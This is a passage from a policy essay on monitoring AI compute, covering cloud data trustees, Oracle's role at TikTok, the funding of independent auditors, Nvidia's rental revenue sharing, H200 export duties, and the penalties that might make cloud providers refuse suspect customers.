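Microsoft went further in Germany by giving another company control over access. In November 2015 it announced a cloud with data centres in Magdeburg and Frankfurt, with T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, acting as data trustee. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had made German customers wary, and Microsoft was fighting a US warrant for emails it stored in Ireland.

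A Microsoft engineer who needed access to customer data to repair a fault had to get permission from the customer or from T-Systems. If T-Systems agreed, it let the engineer in for a limited time and supervised the work. The arrangement was meant to put the data beyond the reach of a US order, because Microsoft could not hand over data it could not access. No US court is known to have tested the arrangement.

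Customers reportedly paid up to a quarter more for the German cloud than for Microsoft's ordinary cloud. The service was also less capable, because it was cut off from Microsoft's global network and new features arrived late. In August 2018 Microsoft stopped accepting new customers. It said that customers' needs had changed and that the cloud's isolation made it hard to offer the same flexibility as elsewhere. It opened ordinary data centres in Germany instead, with no trustee, and closed the old service in October 2021.

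As far as is publicly known, the trustee never failed to protect the data. T-Systems could refuse access to Microsoft's engineers, and Microsoft could not appoint or dismiss T-Systems' managers. But Microsoft wrote the software and decided which features the German cloud would get. Microsoft could also end the arrangement by closing the product, which it did within six years of announcing it.

The customers who chose Microsoft's German cloud wanted a trustee, but there were too few of them for Microsoft to keep it going. Developers would have less reason to pay extra for a trustee that might report them. A monitoring trustee would therefore need a law that stopped the provider from withdrawing the service or also selling a cheaper one without a trustee.

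### Oracle and TikTok

Oracle has a similar job at TikTok, but it also has a financial interest in the result. From 2022 TikTok routed its American users' traffic through Oracle's cloud and set up a separate US subsidiary to control their data. Oracle was to inspect TikTok's software. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on these measures.

The US government decided that TikTok's safeguards were not enough. In 2024 the Justice Department told a federal appeals court that TikTok's software had about two billion lines of code and that Oracle expected to need three years to review it, by which time much of the code would have changed. Congress passed a law that year requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's US business or lose access to the American market.

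The resulting joint venture began work in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each own 15 per cent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent. As the venture's "trusted security partner", Oracle helps review the source code and checks whether the venture follows its security terms. Oracle also stores the data, and one of its executives sits on the seven-member board.

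This separation has taken considerable control away from ByteDance. The venture controls American users' data and retrains the recommendation algorithm on it inside Oracle's cloud. But ByteDance supplied the original algorithm, and TikTok's global business kept advertising and e-commerce in the United States, so ByteDance still has some influence over the software and a financial interest in the app. American users pay nothing directly, so the owners bear the cost of the separation.

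Oracle has a conflict of interest as a monitor, because reporting a serious breach could reduce the value of its shares in the venture and endanger its business with a large customer. In its 2024 annual report, Oracle warned investors that its revenue and profits would suffer if it could no longer serve TikTok. Oracle also has reasons to be strict, because a scandal would damage its reputation and it sells a great deal to the US government. The venture is less than a year old, so there is little record to judge it by. But a government choosing a monitor for OpenAI would do better to pick a firm that neither owns shares in OpenAI nor rents chips to it.

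### A break-up of the cloud companies

Ramzanali would have Congress remove the conflict by forbidding companies that rent out computing infrastructure from owning AI models, applications or software services that depend on it. Amazon would have to part with AWS, and the two companies could not share staff or board members. A federal agency would decide how to classify the hundreds of products that each cloud provider sells, but companies would have to separate even if the agency did nothing.

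Congress has imposed such separations before. In 1906 it stopped railways from owning the coal mines that competed with their customers, and in 1933 it separated banks from much of the securities business. Ramzanali argues that shareholders wouldn't necessarily lose, because they would exchange one asset for another, and some investors believe that the parts of Amazon or Microsoft would be worth more as separate companies. A separate AWS might also win customers who don't want to rent from a competitor.

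Ramzanali is mainly concerned with competition and national security in general, but the proposal would also help with monitoring. An independent Google Cloud would have no Gemini model to favour. Google's researchers might have to rent compute from it, which would give them an outside provider for the first time.

The proposal exempts private clouds, meaning computers that a company owns for its own use, and Ramzanali accepts that it would not change companies like Meta. Google could therefore keep enough chips for its own research and spin off the rest. The most powerful developers might then be the ones with no outside provider to monitor them.

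A cloud provider's investments in AI developers would need separate treatment. If Microsoft spun off its cloud business and kept its OpenAI shares, the new cloud company would have no direct stake in OpenAI. But the same shareholders would own both companies at first, and a large fund might still prefer that the cloud company didn't harm OpenAI. The monitor would also still be paid by the company it monitors, and it would rely on that money more than Microsoft does because it would not have the income from Windows and Office.

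Ramzanali also proposes neutrality rules, which would be easier to introduce than a break-up. A cloud provider could not use non-public data to copy a customer's product or move preferred customers to the front of the queue for scarce chips. It would also have to publish its policies on prices and rationing. These rules address the abuses directly, but enforcing them depends on somebody noticing a violation, and a start-up that waits an extra month for chips may never learn that a rival got them first.

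### The case against separation

The people best able to spot a false reading usually work for the company that built the system, and outsiders who supervise them may not understand their work. In 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. Americans with security clearances supervised the engineers, but many of these supervisors lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work after the report. T-Systems, a large technology company, was better placed to supervise, but it too relied on Microsoft's engineers to explain what they were doing.

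Separation also duplicates staff and systems, which would burden small providers most. Suppose a monitoring unit needs 50 people at $300,000 each, or $15 million a year. That is less than 0.02 per cent of annual revenue for AWS, which takes in more than $100 billion, but 3 per cent for a neocloud with revenue of $500 million. If every provider needed its own trustee, some neoclouds might sell themselves to the hyperscalers whose conflicts of interest prompted the rule.

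Separation could also weaken security, because every additional company with access to the machines is another target for hackers or spies. A trustee that must approve each engineer's visit can delay an urgent repair, and a separate cloud may receive security updates later than the main one. During an attack, even an hour's delay could do more damage than a curious employee would.

These objections are strongest against a trustee that controls access to a whole cloud, as T-Systems did. A trustee that kept only the records of who rented how many chips, and for how long, would need few specialists and no access to code. It could serve many providers, which would spread the cost and let it add up a developer's use across all of them. It would still have to check the records occasionally against power meters or a count of the servers, since a provider protecting a developer could leave chips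 out of the records.

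## Who pays for the monitoring

Whoever funds a monitor could threaten to stop, whether the monitor is an independent keeper of compute records, an auditor, an inspector or a cloud company's own compliance staff. For each of five ways to pay a monitor, the table shows whose approval the monitor needs to keep its income.

| Who pays | Whose favour the monitor needs | What the monitor is tempted to do |
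|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider absorbs the cost | The provider's management | Spend little and find little |
| The customer pays a surcharge | The provider, and the large customers who might leave it | Go easy on the largest customers |
| The developer hires its own monitor | The developer | Accept what the developer declares |
| The state reimburses the provider | The agency that approves the bills | Do whatever the agency will pay for, useful or not |
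| A levy on all compute feeds a pool that assigns and pays monitors | The managers of the pool | Please those managers, who may or may not want accurate reports |

### From the provider's budget to a common pool

If the provider pays for the monitoring, no one has to set up a new fund or send a new bill. This works for records the provider keeps anyway, such as chip-hours. For anything more, the monitoring unit competes for money with departments that bring in customers. A manager who cuts the unit's budget saves money at once, while the violations it would have found may never be discovered.

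A surcharge protects the unit from such cuts if the provider can't spend the money on anything else. But the unit's income then grows with its customers' bills, so it depends most on the largest customers, which it most needs to watch. At the moment, the surcharge alone would seldom drive those customers away. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that customers renewing long rentals of H100s and other Hopper chips have agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. If demand fell, a provider might quietly drop the surcharge and some of the checks it funds to keep a customer.

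A developer that hires its own monitor can choose one with the right skills and trust it with secrets. The White House accord relies on this arrangement, which works tolerably well when anyone can repeat the test. Manufacturers, for example, have long paid laboratories to certify that electrical goods are safe, and a laboratory that certified a dangerous product would soon be found out. It is much harder to repeat a judgement about whether a developer has declared all its training runs.

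US wiretap law provides a model for reimbursing providers. A phone company that helps the police with a wiretap can recover its reasonable expenses. The Associated Press reported in 2013 that AT&T charged $325 to start a wiretap and $10 a day to maintain it. In 1994 Congress also required phone companies to build networks that the police could tap. It authorised $500 million for changes to older equipment, but the companies had to pay for most of the changes to newer equipment. Under another statute, the government reimburses firms for retrieving stored data but generally not for basic telephone records. A compute law could similarly require providers to report chip-hours at their own expense and the government to pay for special investigations.

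An agency that reimburses providers for each request has a reason to ask only for what it needs. But reimbursement covers the cost of the work, such as staff time, and not the business a provider loses by doing it, such as a customer with 10,000 H100s.

A levy could keep a monitor's income from depending on any one customer. American accounting regulation already does part of this. Since 2003, companies with shares traded in the United States have paid an annual fee to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms. A company that dislikes an inspection can't cut off the board's funding, but it still chooses and pays its own auditor. A compute pool would also assign the auditor, so the system's independence would depend on who appointed the pool's managers and whether legislators could divert the money.

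### What half a per cent would buy

A levy of 0.5 per cent on an H100 rented at $2.70 an hour comes to 1.35 cents. On 100,000 chips in constant use, it would raise

$0.0135 × 100,000 × 8,760 hours ≈ $11.8 million a year.

The rental price is about right for the autumn of 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that actual deals with neoclouds averaged $2.74 in mid-October, against a median advertised price of $3.53. At the advertised price, the levy would raise about $15.5 million. H100 rents have risen 35 per cent since January, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. At January's rents, the levy would have raised about $8.8 million, compared with $11.8 million now.

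No public body yet inspects data centres in this way, so any cost estimate has to start from assumptions. The estimate here assumes that each inspector costs $300,000 a year and that a visit takes four people two weeks, including preparation and the report. With $5,000 per person for travel, a visit costs about $72,000. The next table assumes four visits a year to each site and $100,000 a year per site for power meters and network instruments. It shows the cost of monitoring 100,000 chips in either 10 large data centres or 100 small ones.

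| Annual cost | 10 sites | 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people to collect and compare records | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Four visits to each site | $2.9 million | $28.8 million |
| A second team repeating one visit in five | $0.6 million | $5.8 million |
| Meters and instruments | $1.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Total | $7.5 million | $47.6 million |

The levy would cover the large sites and leave about $4 million for administration and disputes. To cover the small sites as well, it would have to be about 2 per cent. The pool could instead make only 40 visits a year to randomly chosen small sites, but the total cost would still be about $16.5 million. The cost of inspection depends much more on the number of buildings than on the number of chips, which is a problem if ownership is spreading to smaller providers.

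A treaty would need inspections, and Cankaya hopes to keep the cost of equipment for checking a rival's data centres below 10 per cent of the cost of the chips and servers, and ideally below 1 per cent. If an H100 with its share of the server costs $35,000, then 100,000 of them cost $3.5 billion. The levy would take about three years to raise 1 per cent of that sum and about thirty to raise 10 per cent.

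A percentage of rent is also an odd basis for the charge. It raises the least money during a slump, when providers are most desperate for tenants and most need watching, and none from a developer that uses its own chips. A fixed charge per unit of computing power would avoid both problems. If the charge for an H100 were 1.35 cents an hour, the charge for a B200, which has about 2.3 times the total processing performance, would be about 3.1 cents, whether Google rented it out or used it for Gemini.

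At that rate the charge would be $118 a year for each H100. It would raise $1.9 billion a year from the 16 million H100-equivalents that may have been running at the end of 2025, far more than these inspections seem to need. A government could therefore set a much lower rate, or exempt clusters too small to train a leading model. It could also collect five years' worth when a chip is sold, which would add about $590 to the $35,000 price. The government would then deal with a few chip makers instead of hundreds of neoclouds. In the United States this would work only for chips sold for domestic use, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

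### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that monitors report differently when they are paid differently comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many polluting plants there have to commission an environmental audit each year. Plants used to choose and pay the audit firms, and the reports went to the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

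They picked 233 of the plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 with the old one. The new system worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Technical staff back-checked a random sample of plants by repeating the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

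Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that honest errors would not produce.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully where the pool paid them, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest auditors. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, a modest improvement for a change that applied only to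 the auditors.

The trial can't show which part of the new system had the largest effect, because random assignment, central payment and back-checks all began together. A second experiment by the same four researchers, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), suggests that more inspection alone would not have been enough. The regulator's own staff made extra visits to a random set of plants. Those plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for violations, but their average emissions did not fall significantly. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

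### When issuers pay for ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but Moody's began charging the borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the gap between the two dates as a natural experiment. While only Moody's charged borrowers, it gave bonds higher ratings on average than S&P did. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

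The consequences were much worse for mortgage securities, which are bonds backed by bundles of home loans. A bank assembling such a security could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the most generous one. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which investigated the crash for the US government. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of them. Payment was one cause, but the agencies also relied on models that took little account of a nationwide fall in house prices.

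Ratings of ordinary company bonds held up far better under the same payment system. One plausible reason is that thousands of companies issue bonds and few of them matter much to an agency's income, whereas a small number of banks arranged most of the mortgage deals. A compute auditor hired by the developers it audits would also depend on a few clients, because only a few developers train the largest models. An auditor that lost OpenAI as a client might lose a large part of its business.

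In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities of this kind, much as the researchers had assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, to study the idea first, and the commission never set up such a system.

### From chimneys to data centres

A legal limit on training compute resembles a limit on emissions, and if developers paid their own auditors, many readings could similarly fall just under it. The number of chips at a site is as easy to recheck as the dust in a chimney. For basic facts like this, a shared pool, with auditors assigned at random and their readings back-checked, would probably improve reporting in data centres too.

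The method suits outside auditors, since a pool can assign one firm to check Microsoft's usage records this year and a different firm next year. It doesn't suit cloud providers themselves, because Google can't be assigned to watch a developer whose chips are in Microsoft's building. Even for auditors, random assignment would be less of a safeguard than in Gujarat, because there are so few developers and firms with the skills to audit them. An auditor that knew it would soon meet OpenAI again, or hoped to sell it advice, would still have a reason to be lenient. The pool would have to forbid its auditors from doing other work for the companies they check.

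A training run is harder to measure a second time than a chimney's smoke, because the run may have finished before the second inspector arrives. A dirty chimney will probably still be dirty a few days later. To check a finished run, the inspector would need records that nobody could have altered in the meantime. Providers could arrange this by regularly sending hashes of their usage logs to the pool.

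Moving auditors between rival companies also carries a risk that hardly arose with chimney inspections. An auditor who had just audited Anthropic might know things that OpenAI would pay to learn. Limiting audits to chip counts, hours and customers' identities would reduce the risk, but the auditors would then learn little about what the chips were doing.

The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that independent payment makes auditors more honest, but a poor guide to how much a pool would change what developers do. Gujarat's regulator already had a legal limit on emissions and the power to close a plant, so it could act on a truthful report. The United States has no general federal limit on training compute, so a report could not show that a developer had exceeded one. The plants were also fairly ordinary businesses, while a developer with a government's help could put far more effort into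 deceiving a second inspector.

### Nvidia's share of the rent

Nvidia has tried keeping an interest in the rental income from chips it sells. In July 2026 it announced the AI Compute Partnership for neoclouds that can't easily borrow the money for its chips. Nvidia reassures lenders by promising to rent the chips itself if the neocloud finds no other customer, typically for six years. In return it takes a share of the rent above an agreed level. The first two partners, Firmus and the Australian operator Sharon AI, signed up for up to 210,000 chips between them, according to TNW's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026).

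Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) illustrate the terms with a GB300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells advice to lenders in this market. They assume that the chip rents for $6.75 an hour in the first year, that Nvidia guarantees $3.68, and that Nvidia takes 40 per cent of the difference. The table shows the chip's income per hour with and without a customer.

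| | Rented at $6.75 | No outside customer |
|---|---|---|
| Neocloud without the guarantee | $6.75 | $0 |
| Neocloud with the guarantee | $5.52 | $3.68 |
| Nvidia | $1.23 | Pays $3.68 |

If a neocloud with doubts about a customer cuts off 10,000 chips for 30 days and finds no replacement, it loses $48.6 million in rent without the guarantee but only about $13.2 million with it. The guarantee therefore makes the neocloud more willing to turn the customer away. The other $35.4 million falls on Nvidia, which gives up its share and has to rent the chips, though it could use them for its own research. While chips are scarce, the neocloud would soon find another tenant and neither company would lose much. In a slump, Nvidia would have a strong reason to prefer that the neocloud not question its customers.

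A share of the rent also gives Nvidia a reason to keep a complete record of rental hours and prices. A neocloud that hid rentals, perhaps to a Chinese developer, would be cheating Nvidia as well as breaking export law. But Nvidia would not gain from discovering that a paying customer was a shell company.

Nvidia apparently also sought control over whom the providers rented to. The Wall Street Journal reported in August (republished by Mint as *Nvidia pauses revenue-sharing deals with AI cloud companies*) that Nvidia had told some providers to rent only to customers it approved, and that it preferred several smaller AI companies to one large tenant. Some providers objected that they should be free to choose their customers. Nishball and colleagues had written in July that a neocloud could rent to anyone it liked, so the terms may have varied or changed.

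The Journal, citing unnamed sources, said that Nvidia had paused some of the deals less than two months after announcing the programme. The newspaper could not establish exactly why. It reported that some Nvidia employees had told customers that the programme might attract the attention of competition authorities, and that it was sensitive how far Nvidia could dictate its customers' business. It also reported that Nvidia's share was 50 per cent of revenue above a base rate meant to cover the provider's costs. According to TNW, Nvidia has never disclosed the percentages.

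Nvidia replied that the business model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware reported this as a denial in *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*, but the denial is narrow, since a programme can remain in place while some of its deals are on hold. TNW added that no regulator had opened an inquiry.

The power to approve tenants could help keep chips away from companies under export restrictions, but according to the Journal, Nvidia used it to shape the market. Nvidia has a commercial motive to do so because its largest customers include companies that design competing chips. If a law required approval and published the criteria, a rejected customer could at least check whether Nvidia had applied them. With a private list, the customer can't tell whether it was rejected for failing a security check or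 for buying too many of Google's chips.

In late August Nvidia put its commitments under these agreements at $36 billion. By 25 October it listed $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds that depended on the neoclouds finding finance and getting the equipment running. Libnanews' *Nvidia* describes this as a maximum that may shrink if they fail to do so. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, expects the revenue share to bring in billions of dollars over the medium to long term. Data-centre sales brought in $107.6 billion in a single quarter, so Nvidia still has far more to gain from selling chips than from the revenue share. But the revenue share would give Nvidia a direct interest in who uses the chips for another six years after the customer has paid for them.

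### A quarter of the H200's price

The US government also earns money from chip sales that it polices. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a Hopper chip more capable than the H100, to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the government. The government collects its share as an import duty, although the chips are going to China.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made independent testing in the United States a condition of a licence to ship the chips to China. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that BIS would still normally refuse applications to send them from anywhere else. Chips that Nvidia could have shipped directly from Taiwan therefore have to enter the United States, where customs can tax them.

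The day after BIS issued its rule, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the tariff covers chips not intended for use in the United States. EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) adds that importers can't claim the usual refund when they re-export the chips.

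This indirect route avoids two legal obstacles, at least on paper. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids BIS from charging a fee for considering a licence application. The president instead used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. An exporter might argue in court that a duty aimed at goods bound for export is in effect an export tax. Troutman (2026) observes that the duty appears to have been a condition for allowing the sales at all, which would help that argument. Nvidia has little reason to bring the case, because it might lose the licences even if it won.

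Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October. If all of them were subject to the duty and their import value matched the sale price, the government received $600 million, about three times BIS's 2025 budget. But the money goes to the Treasury, so BIS officials gain nothing for their agency by approving a licence. Even if the duty raised that much every quarter, the annual total of $2.4 billion would be less than 0.05 per cent of federal revenue. Trump's wish to show that the deal had paid off probably gives the government a stronger reason to approve licences than the money does.

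Independent testing is a real check, but only on the chip itself. The laboratory verifies the chip's performance and security, so it would catch one that is faster than the licence allows, but it can't tell who will use the chip in Shenzhen. If exporters choose and pay the laboratories, they could choose a lenient one, as banks did with rating agencies. BIS could guard against this fairly easily by picking a few chips at random and having a second laboratory repeat the tests.

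To monitor the buyer's conduct, BIS relies on the buyer's own compliance procedures, including its screening of customers. A fixed part of the duty could pay for inspections in China, if Beijing allowed them, but the inspectors' income would then depend on continued sales. On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, and the company has not explained why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Inspectors paid from new sales would have had no new money to count those chips.

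## When a provider gains by doing the job honestly

A levy can pay an outside auditor, but it doesn't replace the income a cloud provider loses when it turns a customer away. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. Familiar cases include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A gatekeeper can stop the misconduct by refusing to cooperate, whereas a whistleblower can only report it.

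### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman argued that making gatekeepers liable is likely to work only if four things are true:

1. The misconduct is serious, and penalties on the wrongdoers themselves don't deter it.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, even if the wrongdoer would rather deal with someone else.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

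Penalties on the wrongdoer may be enough to deter a large American developer such as OpenAI, which the government can fine directly and which has plenty to lose. The government has little power to punish a developer in Shanghai that rents through a shell company, and it can't punish the shell company once its owners have dissolved it. The case for using providers as gatekeepers is therefore much stronger in export control than in domestic safety rules, where a provider would mainly supply evidence.

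Providers have some commercial reasons to be careful. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* notes that investors, lenders and large tenants increasingly expect to see documented compliance. Unlawfully exported chips can also carry a legal "taint" that makes later use or resale a violation. These pressures matter most to a neocloud that borrows to buy chips, because a hyperscaler depends less on lenders and a chip maker has already been paid for the chips.

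The three kinds of firm differ most in how easily a wrongdoer refused by one can go elsewhere. A customer that wants 100,000 chips in one place has few providers to choose from, most of them hyperscalers, so a refusal might well stop the project. A customer that wants 1,000 chips can try dozens of neoclouds. A chip maker's refusal is harder to get around because Nvidia has few rivals, but a banned buyer can still use a distributor or rent from someone who already has the chips.

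A provider can easily detect anything it already tracks for billing. In 2023 the technology blog Interconnected pointed out that hyperscalers already serve banks and are used to demanding audits, so a few more customer checks would add little to their work. A neocloud may have to set up a compliance department before it can run those checks. Nvidia can easily check where a chip is, but it learns who is renting the chip only if the operator tells it.

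The willingness to refuse is harder to judge, since it depends on money.

### What a refusal is worth

Suppose that a provider suspects a customer of breaking the law. If it cares only about profit, it will refuse the customer when

chance of being caught × penalty > profit from serving the customer.

A customer that pays $1 billion a year at a 30 per cent margin earns the provider $300 million in annual profit. If a dishonest provider has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $3 billion to make dishonesty unprofitable on average.

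The highest civil penalty in US export law is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. If the transaction is a year's rent of $1 billion, the maximum is $2 billion. With a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $200 million, which is less than the $300 million profit from serving the customer. A fine of twice the rent deters a provider only if the chance of being caught is more than half the profit margin, so at a 30 per cent margin that chance must be more than 15 per cent.

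BIS might calculate the value differently for remote access. According to WilmerHale, BIS regards a change to a prohibited use as a transfer of the hardware, so the relevant value could be that of the chips. At $2.70 an hour, $1 billion rents about 42,000 H100s for a year. At $35,000 each, including their share of the servers, those chips are worth about $1.5 billion. Twice that is about the $3 billion the example requires. But the customer may stay for several years, and the chips would still count only once.

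BIS does sometimes impose the maximum. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, $252.5 million for sending machines worth about $126 million to the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC through South Korea. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* reports that the company's staff had worried about losing SMIC to competitors. The shipments ran from 2020 to 2022, so the fine came more than three years after the last one. Delay weakens a penalty, since a $2 billion fine five years away is equivalent to about $1.2 billion today for a company with a 10 per cent cost of capital.

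David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, told Congress that the financial penalties were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*. A Senate bill would double the penalty multiple to four times the transaction's value. In the example, the expected penalty would rise to $400 million and the provider would refuse the customer. The bill went to the Banking Committee in June 2026, according to Legilist's *S 4883* (2026).

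Nobody knows the real chance of being caught. BIS completed 1,840 checks on exported goods and their buyers across 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. These covered everything under its controls, not only AI chips. An inspector who finds every chip in place may still not learn who is renting it, so the chance of catching a disguised rental may be below 10 per cent.

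### Losing future chips

BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from any transaction covered by US export rules and bars other companies from dealing with it in those transactions. A neocloud would then get no more Nvidia chips. BIS can impose a temporary denial for up to 180 days without hearing the company first, and can renew it.

The provider in the example faces a fine of up to $2 billion. If losing access to future chips would cost it more than another $1 billion, its total loss would exceed $3 billion and it should refuse the customer. A fast-growing neocloud could easily have that much at stake.

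The provider also has to believe that BIS would cut it off. BIS issued only 29 denial orders in the 2025 fiscal year. It gave Applied Materials a three-year denial order but suspended it on the condition that the company pay the fine and complete two audits. If a provider thinks there is a one-in-five chance that BIS would cut it off, the loss would have to exceed $5 billion to have the same effect. The threat is plausible against a neocloud in Malaysia but much less so against Amazon or Microsoft, whose clouds the US government uses.

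Individuals face up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, which may worry an executive more than any fine on the company. But prosecutors would have to prove what that executive knew, and a company can keep its senior staff from knowing very much.

### When one customer pays most of the bills

CoreWeave's prospectus of March 2025 shows how much a neocloud can depend on one customer. Microsoft accounted for about $1.2 billion, or 62 per cent, of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue of $1.9 billion. CoreWeave made an operating profit of $324 million that year, but its interest bill was larger. There is no suggestion that Microsoft was hiding anything, but a company in this position could hardly have survived losing its main customer, whatever it discovered about that customer.

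The 30 per cent margin understates what such a company loses when it drops a customer. It has already bought the chips, and interest and depreciation continue whether or not anyone uses them. If switching the machines off saves only 15 per cent of the rent, a provider that drops a customer paying $1 billion a year and finds no replacement loses $850 million a year.

Bankruptcy also limits the penalty. The owners of a neocloud worth $1 billion can't lose more than $1 billion, however large the fine. If the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, their expected loss is at most $100 million. If refusing the customer would ruin the company anyway, they have almost nothing to lose by keeping the customer. DayOne, the Johor operator with one dominant customer, is much closer to this position than AWS is. A $1 billion customer makes up less than 1 per cent of AWS's sales.

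Hyperscalers are better gatekeepers for most customers because they can afford to turn business away and to pay a fine. That advantage is smaller when the customer is OpenAI or Anthropic, because hyperscalers own shares in both companies.

### Scarce chips and idle chips

The cost of refusing a customer depends on who else wants the chips. The table applies the model to the same $1 billion customer in four situations, again with a 10 per cent chance of being caught. The first situation is based on the recent 7 per cent fall in B300 rents.

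| What happens to the chips | Cost of refusing, over one year | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer takes them at once for 7 per cent less | $70 million | $0.7 billion |
| The provider hasn't bought them yet and doesn't | $300 million | $3 billion |
| They stand idle for six months, then rent for half the price | $675 million | $6.75 billion |
| They stand idle all year | $850 million | $8.5 billion |

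The maximum fine of twice the rent, $2 billion, is enough only in the first case. So honest refusals during a shortage, such as Nvidia's refusal to keep supplying Megaspeed, are weak evidence of what a firm will do in a slump.

Long contracts make this worse. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity for five to seven years. A provider that signs during a shortage may discover the problem during a slump. It could also face a lawsuit if it ends the contract on suspicion alone.

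### Providers outside the rules

If a customer refused by an honest provider moves to another one, the honest provider loses the rental income without preventing anything. Some alternatives are lawful. A Chinese developer can still rent computing power in Virginia or use a data centre filled with Huawei chips. Other providers are subject to the rules but don't expect anyone to check whether they comply.

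Refusals also make the customer more profitable for any provider still willing to serve it. Suppose most providers have turned the $1 billion customer away, and the last willing one charges $1.5 billion for the same chips. The provider's costs are still $700 million, so its profit rises from $300 million to $800 million. The maximum fine rises too, to $3 billion, but the chance of being caught must now exceed 27 per cent to deter the provider, up from 15 per cent. Wider compliance would therefore leave the worst customers with the providers most willing to take the risk, and inspectors should scrutinise those providers most closely.

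The honest providers have still achieved something, since the customer pays 50 per cent more. They could achieve more by warning one another. US banks may share information about suspected money laundering and are legally protected when they do. Cloud providers would worry that an agreement to refuse the same customer looked like an illegal boycott, so Egan and Heim wanted the government to explain how competition law applies to this kind of information sharing.

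Foreign governments can close some of the gaps. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An inspector could compare these figures with the operator's own records, though they would not identify tenants.

### TD Bank and the lessons of bank reporting

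American banks have had to report suspicious transactions for decades, and the penalties for not doing so can be very large. In October 2024 TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, among other offences, and it and related companies agreed to pay about $3 billion. Between 2018 and early 2024 the bank's automatic monitoring did not cover 92 per cent of its transactions by value, about $18.3 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one launderer gave branch staff over $57,000 in gift cards.

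The bank's profit on those accounts must have been a small fraction of $3 billion. On the simple model, it should have closed them unless it thought the chance of being caught was tiny. But prosecutors found no evidence that the bank had decided to accept launderers as a profitable risk. Senior managers had told the compliance department to keep its budget flat for years while the bank grew. This saved money immediately, and they never had to weigh a customer's business against the risk of a fine. A cloud provider could do the same by keeping its monitoring team at ten people while its data centres doubled in size.

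A cap on growth may have hurt TD Bank more than the fine. Its regulator barred the bank's two US banks from holding more than $434 billion in combined assets. This is the closest banking equivalent to losing access to new chips. A regulator could more credibly threaten to cut off a hyperscaler's supply of new chips than to ban it completely, because existing customers would keep their service.

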